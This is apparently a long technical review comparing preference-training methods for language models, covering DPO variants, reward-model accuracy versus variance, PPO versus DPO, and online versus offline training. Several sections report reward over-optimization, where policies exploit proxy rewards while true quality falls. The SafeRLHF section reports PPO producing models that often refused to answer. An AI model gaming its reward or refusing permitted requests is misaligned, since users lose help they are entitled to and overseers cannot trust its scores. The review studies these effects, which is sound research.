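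In practice, SquaredPO replaces the fixed β for each response with β/t, where t is the response's probability divided by its reference probability, so the coefficient grows as the response becomes less likely. The paper argues that this pulls a falling preferred response back toward its reference probability. It also makes the gradient fade much sooner. Suppose that the preferred response stays at its reference probability while the dispreferred one falls 5 nats below its own. At β = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, the DPO loss has dropped only from 0.693 to 0.668, and its gradient is almost as strong as at the start. The SquaredPO loss has dropped to 0.0006.

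The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct for four epochs on TL;DR, a dataset of preferences between summaries of Reddit posts. Of the preferred responses that became less likely in the first epoch, 99.63% kept falling in every later epoch under DPO, compared with 4.21% under SquaredPO. For Qwen2-0.5B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, the shares were 35.57% and 1.64%, so how often the decline continues under DPO depends on the model and data. Displacement still occurred under SquaredPO in the Llama run, but the falls in likelihood were smaller than under DPO.

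### Does halting the fall improve behavior?

Displacement often seems benign in ordinary chat training. Razin and colleagues acknowledge that DPO has often improved general instruction following, and *AIPO* (2024) reports that performance improved with a variant of DPO even though preferred and dispreferred responses both became less likely. *AIPO* still adds a likelihood term as a precaution against rapid changes in the model's output.

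The SquaredPO experiments show a benefit mainly when training goes on too long. GPT-4 compared each model's summaries with those of the model before preference training.

| Epochs | DPO win rate | SquaredPO win rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51.8% | 50.8% |
| 2 | 45.0% | 50.6% |
| 4 | 34.7% | 51.0% |

SquaredPO prevented the decline but never made the summaries much better than they were at the start. After one epoch, SquaredPO and DPO also scored nearly the same on general chat benchmarks. This evidence suggests that stopping DPO after one epoch works about as well as using SquaredPO, although the researchers used standard DPO settings and did not tune them for SquaredPO.

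The DPO-Shift results show more clearly that making preferred responses more likely need not improve quality. With f = 0.95, the typical probability per token of preferred test responses was about 0.22, compared with 0.05 under DPO. But on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark scored out of 10, Llama-3-8B scored 6.44 with DPO-Shift at this setting and 6.51 with DPO, while Qwen2-7B scored 6.88 with both. Llama's best score was 6.74, at f = 0.9, and it scored only 6.12 at f = 0.5, the setting that protects preferred responses most. Yang, Jiang and colleagues also report that a judge model preferred DPO-Shift's responses when f was close to 1. But they had told the judge to consider how close each response was to the reference answer, which favors a method that keeps such answers likely.

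A decline in performance can also be attributed to displacement too quickly. In *ACPO*, before preference training, the image-and-text model InternVL3-14B scored 88.48 on POPE, a test of whether models report objects that are not in an image. It scored 86.89 after DPO and 89.22 after ACPO, which weakens the push against dispreferred responses once the margin is large enough. *ACPO* attributes DPO's lower score to displacement. But under DPO, the preferred responses' implicit reward fell from its peak to about +2. Because it was still positive, those responses were more likely than under the reference policy, so the score fell without displacement in Razin and colleagues' sense.

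*The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (Yuan, 2026) reports accuracy losses even when a likelihood term kept the probability of preferred responses steady. Yuan trained Qwen3.5-4B eight times on preferences about financial filings, using a length-normalized version of DPO. After training, the preferred responses' implicit reward was close to zero, and more than 96% of the margin came from making dispreferred responses less likely. The table gives average accuracy on three tasks.

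| Task | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting fields from a filing | 97.5% | 97.0% |
| Writing a tool call in JSON, a structured data format | 98.8% | 95.2% |
| Routing a query to one of five labels | 93.8% | 63.6% |

The routing task had no preference pairs of its own. On some queries the model invented labels in the right style, such as "TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2", but more often it chose a valid label that was wrong. The likelihood term had protected the preferred responses in the training data, but the log-probability of the correct routing labels still fell by 1.47 nats per token. For correct tool calls the drop was not much smaller, at 1.04 nats per token, but accuracy on that task fell by only 3.5 points.

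Yuan did not run the same training without the likelihood term, so it is unclear whether the term reduced the damage or contributed to it. Yuan also tested only one small model and updated only 0.034% of its parameters. But the results show that a model can lose other abilities even when the likelihoods of preferred responses stay steady.

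## Does a more accurate reward model produce a better policy?

A more accurate reward model does not reliably produce a better policy. Developers usually judge reward models by reward accuracy, because RLHF trains the policy on the reward model's scores and better predictions of people's preferences would seem to mean better scores. But accuracy only measures whether the model ranks the responses correctly within a fixed set of pairs. Training uses responses that the policy writes itself, and it depends on how far apart their scores are. It also pushes the policy toward the highest-scoring responses, including those that score highly by mistake.

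### Rewards that are right but nearly equal

PPO and GRPO change a response's probability according to its advantage, which is roughly how far its reward lies above the policy's average. If all of a policy's likely responses get nearly the same reward, every advantage is close to zero and the policy hardly changes.

In the example below, the policy gives three of four responses a probability of one third each and almost never writes the fourth. Each response has its own logit, and the learning rate is set so that one step changes each likely response's logit by that response's advantage.

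| Response | True reward | Reward from model 1 | Probability after one step | Reward from model 2 | Probability after one step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 3 | 1.00 | 0.350 | 1.0 | 0.472 |
| Good | 2 | 0.95 | 0.333 | 0.2 | 0.212 |
| Fair | 1 | 0.90 | 0.317 | 0.6 | 0.316 |
| Gibberish | 0 | 0.00 | almost 0 | 0.0 | almost 0 |

Model 1 ranks all six pairs correctly, while model 2 ranks the fair response above the good one, so its accuracy is 83%. Yet one step with model 2 raises the average true reward from 2 to 2.16, while one step with model 1 raises it to only 2.03. Both models' rewards run from 0 to 1, but most of model 1's range separates gibberish, which the policy never writes, from everything else.

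*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a policy improves slowly when reward variance is low. Reward variance is the variance of the reward model's scores over responses sampled from the policy. The time needed to raise the average reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to the initial variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 raises this minimum tenfold. The same bound applies to raising the true reward, however accurate the reward model is. When the variance is low, the gradient and its higher derivatives are all small, so the gradient cannot grow quickly.

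They also show that, for a policy with a separate logit for each response, training with a perfectly accurate reward model can take arbitrarily long to improve the policy. A reward model that ranks almost every pair wrongly can improve such a policy quickly if it gives one good response a much higher reward than all the others. Higher accuracy doesn't itself slow training, since at almost any level of accuracy some reward models improve the policy quickly and others slowly.

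GRPO would remove model 1's disadvantage in the example because it divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The policy would then learn faster from model 1 than from model 2. But the division also magnifies reward differences that are only noise.

### Testing the effect of variance

Razin and colleagues tested the theory on Pythia-2.8B, using an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of UltraFeedback pairs and pairs generated by the policy. They also made a version of the true reward that kept every ranking but shrank the differences between rewards. The table shows three of the trained models and the two perfectly accurate rewards, all normalized to the same scale.

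| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's own responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's own pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained on UltraFeedback pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward, differences shrunk | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |

The researchers then trained the policy on each reward with RLOO, a simpler alternative to PPO that compares each response's reward with those of other responses to the same prompt. After one epoch, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance, but −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses and −0.51 with accuracy on UltraFeedback. For the first couple of epochs, training on one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on the true reward did. With longer training,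 the gains in true reward from the learned models leveled off sooner than those from the true reward, and sometimes reversed.

These correlations depend heavily on the choice of rewards. Among the five trained models, variance and accuracy on the policy's own responses rise together, so those runs cannot separate their effects. The evidence that variance matters independently comes from the perfectly accurate rewards, one of which was designed to have low variance.

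High variance also helps little without accuracy. When Razin and colleagues trained several policies with four public reward models, the model with the highest variance produced the largest gain in its own reward but not in the true reward. Which reward model worked best depended on the policy.

### Harmless and helpful errors

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) examines which reward errors affect training. An error on a response the policy almost never writes has little effect. An error also tends to be harmless if the response still scores below the policy's average, because training generally won't make that response more likely.

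Some errors in a reward model help training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1, a mediocre one has 0.8 and all others have −1, and the policy is initially much more likely to write the mediocre response than the best one. Training on the true reward first moves almost all the probability to the mediocre response and then stalls, because the variance of the reward across the policy's responses is then close to zero. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 avoids this delay.

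Verifiable rewards can cause the same problem. When Shang and colleagues asked Qwen3-1.7B to satisfy two constraints and gave half credit for each, the model sometimes learned only the easier one. In those cases, rewarding the model only when it satisfied both constraints could teach it both.

They also designed a new accuracy measure that ignores a wrong ranking if the dispreferred responses all score below the policy's average reward. In tests with 13 reward models and four policies of up to 3 billion parameters, the new measure usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative, so it is still a poor guide for choosing a reward model.

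### What benchmark scores predict

In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) introduced a benchmark in which a reward model usually has to pick the one correct response out of four. They compared reward models' benchmark scores with how well the models performed in two uses. The first was best-of-N sampling, in which a fixed policy writes N responses and the reward model picks one. Across 113 reward models with N = 16, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with performance on other tasks. Best-of-N depends only on which response scores highest, so the size of the differences doesn't matter, and a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal.

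The second use was PPO training, where the benchmark was much less informative. Malik and colleagues trained Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open model that had been through supervised fine-tuning only, with 17 different reward models. The benchmark helped identify poor reward models, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 gave similarly good policies, about as good as the version of the model trained with DPO.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy. These reward models had been trained from a different starting model than the policy. Results also fell sharply when a reward model was trained on different prompts than those used in PPO. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend reusing the training recipe of a good reward model instead of downloading the model itself.

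Reward model benchmarks can also fail to predict that a policy will collapse. *R-Align* (2026) compares two generative reward models, which are language models that write out their judgments. The two had similar benchmark scores, and the reward rose steadily when each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy. But one policy kept improving on general, science, coding and instruction-following tests, while the other's performance collapsed.

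In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026), more accurate judges usually produced worse policies on a creative writing task. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on Reddit votes was the reference for quality. Smaller judges were trained to predict its preferences, some reasoning before they answered and others answering directly. The policy repeatedly wrote two stories, a judge picked one, and DPO trained the policy on that pair. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size, but the direct judges produced policies with a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons. In a separate test, a reasoning judge with 79.2% accuracy produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge with 82.3% accuracy.

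The comparison does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse for training policies, because the two kinds of judge were trained by different methods. The reference model also answered directly, so the direct judges may have shared its biases. When Raychev and colleagues had another model compare 80 pairs of stories from the two kinds of policy, it preferred the story from the policy trained with a direct judge in only 42 pairs. In one setting, 94% of the stories from a policy trained with a direct judge opened with the same line, so a high rating did not mean varied writing.

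### The rise and fall of true quality

A reward model can also become less accurate during policy training, as the policy's responses move away from those the reward model was trained on. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows this in a toy problem. The reward model was accurate on the initial policy's samples, but its accuracy dropped as the policy changed, and the true reward rose at first and then fell. Retraining the reward model for the current policy let the policy improve again.

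This is over-optimization, a rise in the measured reward while the quality it stands for falls. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it with a 6-billion-parameter "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the gold model's preferences, then optimized against the proxies. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, two formulas described the gain in gold reward:

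best-of-N: gain = d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d · (a − b · log d)

The constants a and b depend on the method and the reward model. Under the first formula, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence at the peak. Under the second, it peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to zero at about 7.4 times the KL divergence at the peak.

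Larger proxy reward models and more training data both raised the gold reward, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A KL penalty did not improve the gold reward at a given divergence. It only kept the policy closer to its starting point, much as stopping training early would, but Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

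### Over-optimization without a reward model

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall with DPO, even though it never scores new responses with a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC, a similar method whose loss is zero once the margin is large enough. For each, they tried seven values of β and used GPT-4 to compare the summaries with those in the dataset.

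Win rates rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference. With a small β, the best result often came after only a quarter of an epoch. The reinforcement-learning formula also fitted these win rates, but a quadratic in d fitted about equally well. IPO over-optimized less than the other two methods. Among models of the same size, the accuracy of the implicit reward had no discernible relationship with the win rate.

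Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the problem of uncompared responses discussed earlier, in which further training can make bad responses outside the data more likely. Win rates at first improved as preferred responses became less likely, so a fall in their likelihood is not always harmful.

### Heavy-tailed errors

Developers use a KL penalty partly to limit the damage from reward errors. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail if the errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential. A policy can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy, with almost no improvement in true quality.

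The proof uses a policy that makes extreme rewards slightly more common. Suppose this policy writes a response with a reward above t with probability 10/t, which adds at least about 10 to its average reward. Its KL divergence from the reference policy depends on how rare such responses were under the reference policy.

| Extreme reward t | How often the policy earns it | KL if the original probability was 1/t³ | KL if it was exp(−t) |
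|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.15 | 9.9 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 10.0 |

As t grows, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero with the heavy tail (third column) but stays near 10 with the light tail (last column). A heavy tail also makes the normalizer Z(x) in the formula for the optimal policy infinite at every β, so no optimum exists. This cannot happen to a language model with a length limit, because it has finitely many responses and therefore a highest reward. But a policy could still gain a lot from a few extreme errors with very little KL divergence.

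The theorem shows that such policies exist, but it doesn't show that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models and found reward distributions consistent with light tails. They also searched for token sequences with extreme rewards. A policy that produced the highest-reward sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.02 in reward.

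Light-tailed errors alone do not prevent over-optimization. Kwa and colleagues prove that lowering β can raise true quality without limit if the errors are both light-tailed and independent of quality. But a reward model might score very good and very bad responses exactly right and make large random errors on ordinary ones. The highest scores would then go mostly to ordinary responses with large positive errors, and strong enough optimization would return average quality to its starting level. This kind of dependence between error and quality might explain why quality fell in the experiments by Gao and colleagues.

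### Data and model size

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, study how far a policy can usefully move with a reward model trained on M comparisons. In their theoretical model, the maximum gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of log M or of the KL divergence, whichever is smaller. Doubling the data would therefore justify only about 0.7 nats of additional divergence. Increasing the data from 600 to 300,000 comparisons would raise the maximum gain by about 40%.

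They tested the data side of this law with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, but plain log M explained 99.0%, so the experiment is stronger evidence for slow growth than for the square root. The tests also used best-of-N and reweighted samples from a fixed policy, so it remains open whether the law holds when the policy itself is trained.

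The benefit of a larger reward model is more consistent across studies. Raychev and colleagues found that larger direct judges, up to 14 billion parameters, produced better 4-billion-parameter policies, although the 8-billion-parameter reasoning judge did slightly better than the 14-billion one. The experiments with DPO and similar methods also fit this pattern. The 1-billion-parameter model over-optimized most, and its implicit reward depended more on length than the larger models' did. In DPO, enlarging the policy also enlarges the implicit reward model, so this result does not show that larger policies are safer to train against a separate reward model.

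There is less evidence about policy size. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues found a weak dependence on policy size but tested only two sizes, 1.2 and 6 billion parameters. The larger policy gained less from training, but gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both. Using a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, Raychev and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter policy peaked around step 130 and a 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320. These results may be compatible, because a larger policy could reach the same divergence in fewer steps.

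## Does PPO beat DPO?

PPO usually beats DPO when both learn from the same fixed set of preference pairs. The margin is small on general chat benchmarks and larger on programming problems, but PPO takes several times as much compute. When DPO also trains on fresh responses, it roughly matches reinforcement learning on chat and math.

Few of the experiments behind this answer isolate the effect of the algorithm. PPO writes new responses during training and can use prompts that nobody has labeled, so a PPO run and a DPO run with the same labels can learn from very different amounts of text. Sometimes one method gets more tuning than the other, and many automatic judges favor long answers.

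### The original claim

Rafailov and colleagues claimed in the original DPO paper that DPO was at least as effective as PPO. Besides the movie-review experiment, they relied on two larger tests. In the first, they used DPO and PPO to train the same fine-tuned version of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, to summarize Reddit posts. At a temperature of 0, where the model always picks its most likely next token, GPT-4 preferred DPO's summaries to human-written ones about 61% of the time and PPO's 57% of the time. At higher temperatures, PPO's summaries could become as poor as those of GPT-J without fine-tuning, while DPO's declined less.

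Rafailov and colleagues had barely tuned DPO's β, and PPO had extra unlabeled prompts, so this test did not obviously favor DPO. But the result depended on how they worded GPT-4's prompt. When they asked GPT-4 only which of the two models' summaries was better, DPO won 47% of the time. When they also asked which was more concise, DPO won 54%. Human raters preferred DPO's summaries 58% of the time. They used the second prompt for their main results because, with the first, GPT-4 chose long and repetitive summaries more often than people did.

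The second test, on dialogue, hardly involved PPO. Rafailov and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with DPO on HH-RLHF and compared it with a PPO model they downloaded. They could not find a prompt or temperature at which the downloaded model beat the base Pythia model. They used best-of-128 sampling as a stand-in for PPO, and DPO matched or exceeded it. This is a respectable result for DPO, but weak evidence of what a well-run PPO could have done.

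### A better-tuned PPO

Xu and colleagues asked why DPO led academic benchmarks while the most successful commercial chatbots used PPO. They compared the two on dialogue and on two sets of competitive programming problems, APPS and CodeContest. For programming, PPO's reward was 10 if a program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. They also tested iterative DPO, which builds its preference pairs from the model's own responses.

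| Task and model | Before | DPO | Iterative DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF dialogue, Llama 2 7B (reward score) | 0.532 | 0.611 | 0.678 | 0.718 |
| APPS, easiest problems, Code Llama 7B | 30.0% | – | 20.9% | 29.4% |
| APPS, easiest problems, Code Llama 13B | 33.7% | – | 33.0% | 36.4% |
| APPS, easiest problems, Code Llama 34B | 38.6% | – | 34.2% | 44.4% |
| CodeContest, Code Llama 34B | 15.2% | 0.0% | 3.2% | 22.4% |

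The dialogue scores come from a reward model that was not used in training. PPO beat both forms of DPO in every row, though on APPS it did not improve on the 7-billion-parameter model it started from. On 100 dialogue prompts, GPT-4 preferred PPO's response 42 times and DPO's 30 times, with 28 ties. Human raters also preferred PPO, 45 to 29. Neither the reward score nor GPT-4's instructions corrected for length, so longer answers may explain some of PPO's lead in dialogue, but they cannot explain its lead in programming, where a program has to pass the tests.

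Three changes to PPO were decisive for programming. Advantage normalization rescales the advantages in each batch to a common mean and spread. Larger batches, of 512 responses instead of 64, average out more noise in each update. The third change slowly updates the reference policy as a moving average of the weights of the policy in training. Each row below adds one change to the row above it.

| Version | Dialogue reward | APPS, easiest | APPS, hardest | CodeContest, 1,000 tries |
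|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before PPO | 0.532 | 38.6% | 3.9% | 12.0% |
| Basic PPO | 0.706 | 18.0% | 1.1% | 7.7% |
| + advantage normalization | 0.716 | 38.1% | 11.4%* | 15.4% |
| + larger batches | 0.716 | 42.3% | 7.5% | 19.6% |
| + moving reference | 0.718 | 44.4% | 9.1% | 21.4% |

\*The starred figure is for problems of medium difficulty; on the hardest ones, this version solved 4.6%.

Basic PPO solved fewer than half as many of the easiest APPS problems as the model it started from, so PPO would look harmful from that result alone. In dialogue, however, basic PPO already scored well above DPO's 0.611, and the three changes added almost nothing. The moving reference also changes the objective, because the KL penalty no longer ties the policy to a fixed starting point. The full version of PPO is therefore not solving the problem from which DPO was derived.

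The programming comparison also gave PPO more opportunity to learn from the tests. On APPS, iterative DPO trained for one epoch on five programs per problem. Xu and colleagues stopped it early because it was making the model worse. PPO trained for 16 epochs and generated new programs throughout, and they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. On CodeContest, they trained a model with plain DPO on programs supplied with the dataset, and it ended up producing meaningless code. They tried several batch sizes and three values of β for DPO, but report only one learning rate. DPO's success rate of zero looks more like a training failure than a fair measure of what the method can do.

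PPO was at least less dependent on prior fine-tuning. When Xu and colleagues trained Code Llama 13B on APPS with DPO, its average success rate was 12.8% if they had first fine-tuned it on solutions and 0.24% if they had not. With PPO, the rates were 15.1% and 13.8%.

Their safety experiment has a different imbalance. They trained Llama 2 7B on SafeRLHF, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Their main comparison is between PPO trained on all the pairs and DPO trained only on pairs with one safe and one unsafe response. Results in their appendix allow a comparison on the same pairs. They measured helpfulness relative to Beaver, a published model.

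| Training pairs | PPO helpfulness | PPO safe responses | DPO helpfulness | DPO safe responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.69 | 99.5% | −1.62 | 71.8% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe responses | 5.88 | 92.6% | 2.46 | 80.8% |
| Only one safe and one unsafe response | −8.04 | 94.9% | −2.86 | 95.8% |

PPO did much better on the full dataset, even though DPO had extra fine-tuning on safe responses. On the most heavily filtered data, DPO was slightly safer and much less unhelpful. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model learns only about safety from this data, and since a refusal is always safe, PPO often produced a model that declined to answer.

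### How much the algorithm matters

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* is the cleanest comparison of the two algorithms on fixed data. It starts from Tulu 2 13B, an open model based on Llama 2, and measures performance on 11 benchmarks. The table shows the steps to the best model, changing one ingredient at a time.

| Training | Average score | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 56.8 | |
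| DPO on HH-RLHF | 58.1 | +1.3 |
| DPO on UltraFeedback instead | 61.0 | +2.9 |
| PPO instead of DPO | 62.2 | +1.2 |
| Reward model of 70 billion parameters instead of 13 billion | 62.8 | +0.6 |
| More math and code prompts | 62.4 | −0.4 |

The researchers rank data as the most important ingredient, followed by the algorithm, the reward model and the prompts. Across 14 preference datasets, DPO's average score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0, so a poor choice of data could lower the score far more than the choice of algorithm could. The reward model and prompts mattered more for narrow goals. The larger reward model raised accuracy on GSM8K, the grade-school math problems, from 53% to 58%. In separate runs that used GSM8K's own training questions as prompts, PPO reached 62%, up from 46% before preference training.

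One study compared PPO and DPO on five datasets, using the same labeled pairs and prompts for both methods. PPO beat DPO on every dataset, by between 0.1 and 1.2 points and 0.7 on average. The researchers had tuned both methods in pilot runs, trying three learning rates and three values of β for DPO. The average gap is not much larger than the noise seems to be, since they report 62.2 for PPO on UltraFeedback in one place and 61.7 for the same setup in another.

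The results also differed widely between skills, which the average doesn't show. PPO was better at coding on all five datasets, by 2.9 points on average. Its average advantage in safety was 2.3 points, but all of it came from one dataset, Chatbot Arena, where PPO scored 79.4 and DPO 67.3. On the other four, DPO was ahead by an average of 0.2 points. DPO was also more truthful on four of the five datasets, by 8 points on one of them.

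Length probably does not explain PPO's gains in coding, but it may matter for chat. PPO led by an average of 3.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length, but Nathan Lambert, one of the researchers, described the PPO models as "extremely yappy" in Interconnects' *RLHF roundup* (2024) and took them as a warning against trusting AlpacaEval blindly. The gains may also come from step-by-step reasoning, which PPO-trained models were much more likely to use on math problems. The researchers did not isolate the cause. Lambert summed up the work as "PPO gets the best model, but we don't know why" in *Fine-tuning a “good” model with PPO* (2024).

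### DPO with fresh responses

Comparisons of PPO with ordinary DPO change both the loss and the source of the responses. Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) separated the two in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with offline DPO, whose responses all come from the starting model, and with online DPO, which draws new responses from the current model at every step. They also tried GRPO and a version of DPO that updated the generating model only every ten steps. A reward model scored the chat responses, and an answer checker scored the math. GPT-4o judged both chat benchmarks.

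| Training | Math500 | AlpacaEval 2, length-corrected | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.4% | 21.3% | 27.8 |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 38.3% | 38.2 |
| DPO, refreshed every 10 steps | 57.2% | 59.4% | 43.0 |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 60.1% | 50.4 |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 55.0% | 54.3 |

In experiments by Lanchantin and colleagues, switching from offline to online DPO improved every score by more than the gap between online DPO and GRPO. Online DPO and GRPO were about equal on math, and each scored higher on one of the two chat benchmarks. With an older version of GPT-4 as the judge, online DPO scored higher on both. The reward model gave higher scores to long responses, and responses grew longer during online chat training, so the researchers used a length-corrected reward to choose checkpoints.

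These results seem to conflict with the failure of iterative DPO on programming problems. But Xu and colleagues sampled programs for APPS from the starting model instead of a repeatedly updated one. When the starting model produced no correct program, they used a solution from the dataset as the preferred response. Lanchantin and colleagues skipped such problems, so their model did not train on unfamiliar text. Either difference, or the difficulty of the programming tasks, could explain the conflict.

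Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues (2025), in *RLHF Algorithms Ranked*, addressed unequal tuning by giving each of 17 algorithms the same tuning budget, a grid of three values for each of three settings. They trained a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model on summarization and dialogue. DPO, IPO, GRPO, best-of-N training and REINFORCE, a simple policy-gradient method, ranked highest, and PPO was not among them. This is the best recent evidence against PPO, but it isn't evidence against reinforcement learning, since GRPO and REINFORCE are reinforcement learning methods too. The version of DPO they tested was also online.

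An equal grid may still put PPO at a disadvantage, because PPO has more settings that can be chosen badly. Most of the best runs used the lowest or nearly lowest learning rate, so better values may lie outside the grid. The judge, a larger Gemma model, was right only about 70% of the time. If its errors were random, a true ten-point difference between two win rates would shrink to four points, and with 200 prompts each measured win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 points. The results are enough to identify a group of good algorithms but not to rank them reliably.

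### Results that change with size and task

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compares DPO with variants of GRPO on Qwen 2.5 models, using the same code, optimizer and learning rate. On GSM8K, DPO was slightly ahead at 0.5 billion parameters, 34.0% to 32.5%. At 1.5 billion, the best GRPO variant scored 58.0% and DPO 49.1%, a difference far larger than the variation between runs.

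That nine-point lead did not carry over to the harder problems in MATH, where the same GRPO variant, DPO and three other methods scored within 0.54 points of one another. Li suggests that the choice of algorithm matters most where the score depends on formatting the answer correctly. Two other GRPO variants scored 39.6% and 5.2% on GSM8K at the same model size, so a poor version of reinforcement learning can score lower than DPO. Li did not run GRPO on the 3- and 7-billion-parameter models, so it is unknown whether the lead would hold at those sizes.

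DPO has also beaten GRPO on specialized tasks. *Self-Guided Plan Extraction for Instruction-Following Tasks with Goal-Conditional Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a language model to write plans for another system to carry out. The success rate was 21% with DPO and 18% with GRPO. DPO may have done better because the task amounts to choosing the better of several plans. *StatLLaMA* (2026) trained a small model for statistics and switched from GRPO to DPO after disappointing results. Starting from the same fine-tuned model, DPO reached 57.9% on GSM8K, while two GRPO runs reached 55.4% and 57.2%. These results show that a small team can get more out of DPO than GRPO, though not that DPO is better in general.

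### What the extra computation buys

In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, training a 13-billion-parameter model took 9 hours with DPO and three days with PPO, plus about 10 hours to train PPO's reward model. Generating responses took up more than 95% of PPO's training time. Generating 512 responses at a time instead of 64 cut a 60-hour run to 12 hours, but lowered PPO's average score from 61.7 to 61.1. DPO scored 61.0 on the same data, so PPO had almost no advantage when its training time was close to DPO's.

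The best argument for ordinary DPO is that a developer who wants a good general chatbot and can make only one improvement would probably gain more from better preference data than from PPO. The argument is weaker for a developer who has plenty of computing power and a reliable way to check new answers, because PPO can keep learning from problems that nobody has labeled. The programming results also suggest that larger models benefit more from PPO. Lambert reported in Interconnects that people in industry privately put PPO's advantage at well over 5% on average, but they did not say on which benchmarks, and the published comparisons on general chat show no advantage that large.

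Online DPO also has to generate and score responses during training, so using it to avoid this choice still takes substantial computation. Refreshing the generating model less often makes generation more efficient, because many machines can then write responses in parallel without waiting for each update. In the math experiment by Lanchantin and colleagues, DPO scored 58.9% on Math500 when the model was refreshed only every 100 steps, as good as refreshing it at every step. They found the same interval too unstable to use in chat training.

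## Why does training on fresh samples help?

Fresh samples probably help for two reasons. They let the algorithm correct the responses that the policy currently generates, and a separate reward model often scores those responses more accurately than the policy's own implicit reward does. It is still unclear how much each contributes.

Fresh samples help even when the reward model is trained on the same preference pairs that DPO uses. This is puzzling because the reward model has no other information about people's preferences, and nobody labels the new responses. According to the data processing inequality, a theorem of information theory, no computation on a dataset can add information about whatever the data describe. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, add that sampling isn't strictly necessary even for RLHF, because one could in principle calculate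 the optimal policy directly from the reward model.

Yet they found a large gap between online and offline DPO in a controlled experiment, which trained Pythia models to summarize Reddit posts. The offline run used human-labeled pairs. For the online run, they trained a reward model on the same pairs, sampled 25 summaries per prompt from the policy, and applied DPO to the highest- and lowest-scoring ones. Both runs had the same starting model, settings and number of training steps. The online win rate was 10 to 12 points higher, with GPT-4o as the judge. A round of online training also improved a model that had already been through offline DPO.

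This is consistent with the inequality, which limits what the best possible learner could extract from the pairs. DPO may fall well short of that limit, so the question is what information in the pairs offline training fails to use.

### Five explanations put to the test

*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo et al., 2024) tested five explanations for the gap on four datasets, using the IPO loss for both online and offline training. An 11-billion-parameter model provided the preference labels in place of humans. The policy and the learned preference model had 770 million parameters each. At the same KL divergence from the starting model, online training generally achieved a higher win rate, even though the researchers tried several settings for offline training and only one for online.

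| Possible explanation | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Online data are more varied | Save all the pairs from an online run, shuffle them and train offline | Little improvement, except on Chatbot Arena |
| Offline responses are too poor | Train offline on pairs from the finished online policy | Only slightly better than the starting model |
| Policies are worse classifiers than preference models | Compare policies' accuracy with their win rates | Policies were less accurate, but accuracy did not predict win rate |
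| The loss compares two responses | Only imitate the winning response | The gap remained, except on Chatbot Arena |
| The policies are too small | Train policies with up to 11 billion parameters | The gap narrowed slowly |

The shuffling test is the most informative. Training on the saved pairs in their original order reproduces the online run, because the policy receives exactly the same batches, so the shuffled run differs only in order. A full shuffle lost most of the benefit, but a little shuffling did no harm, which fits Lanchantin and colleagues' finding that the generating model can lag a few steps behind the policy.

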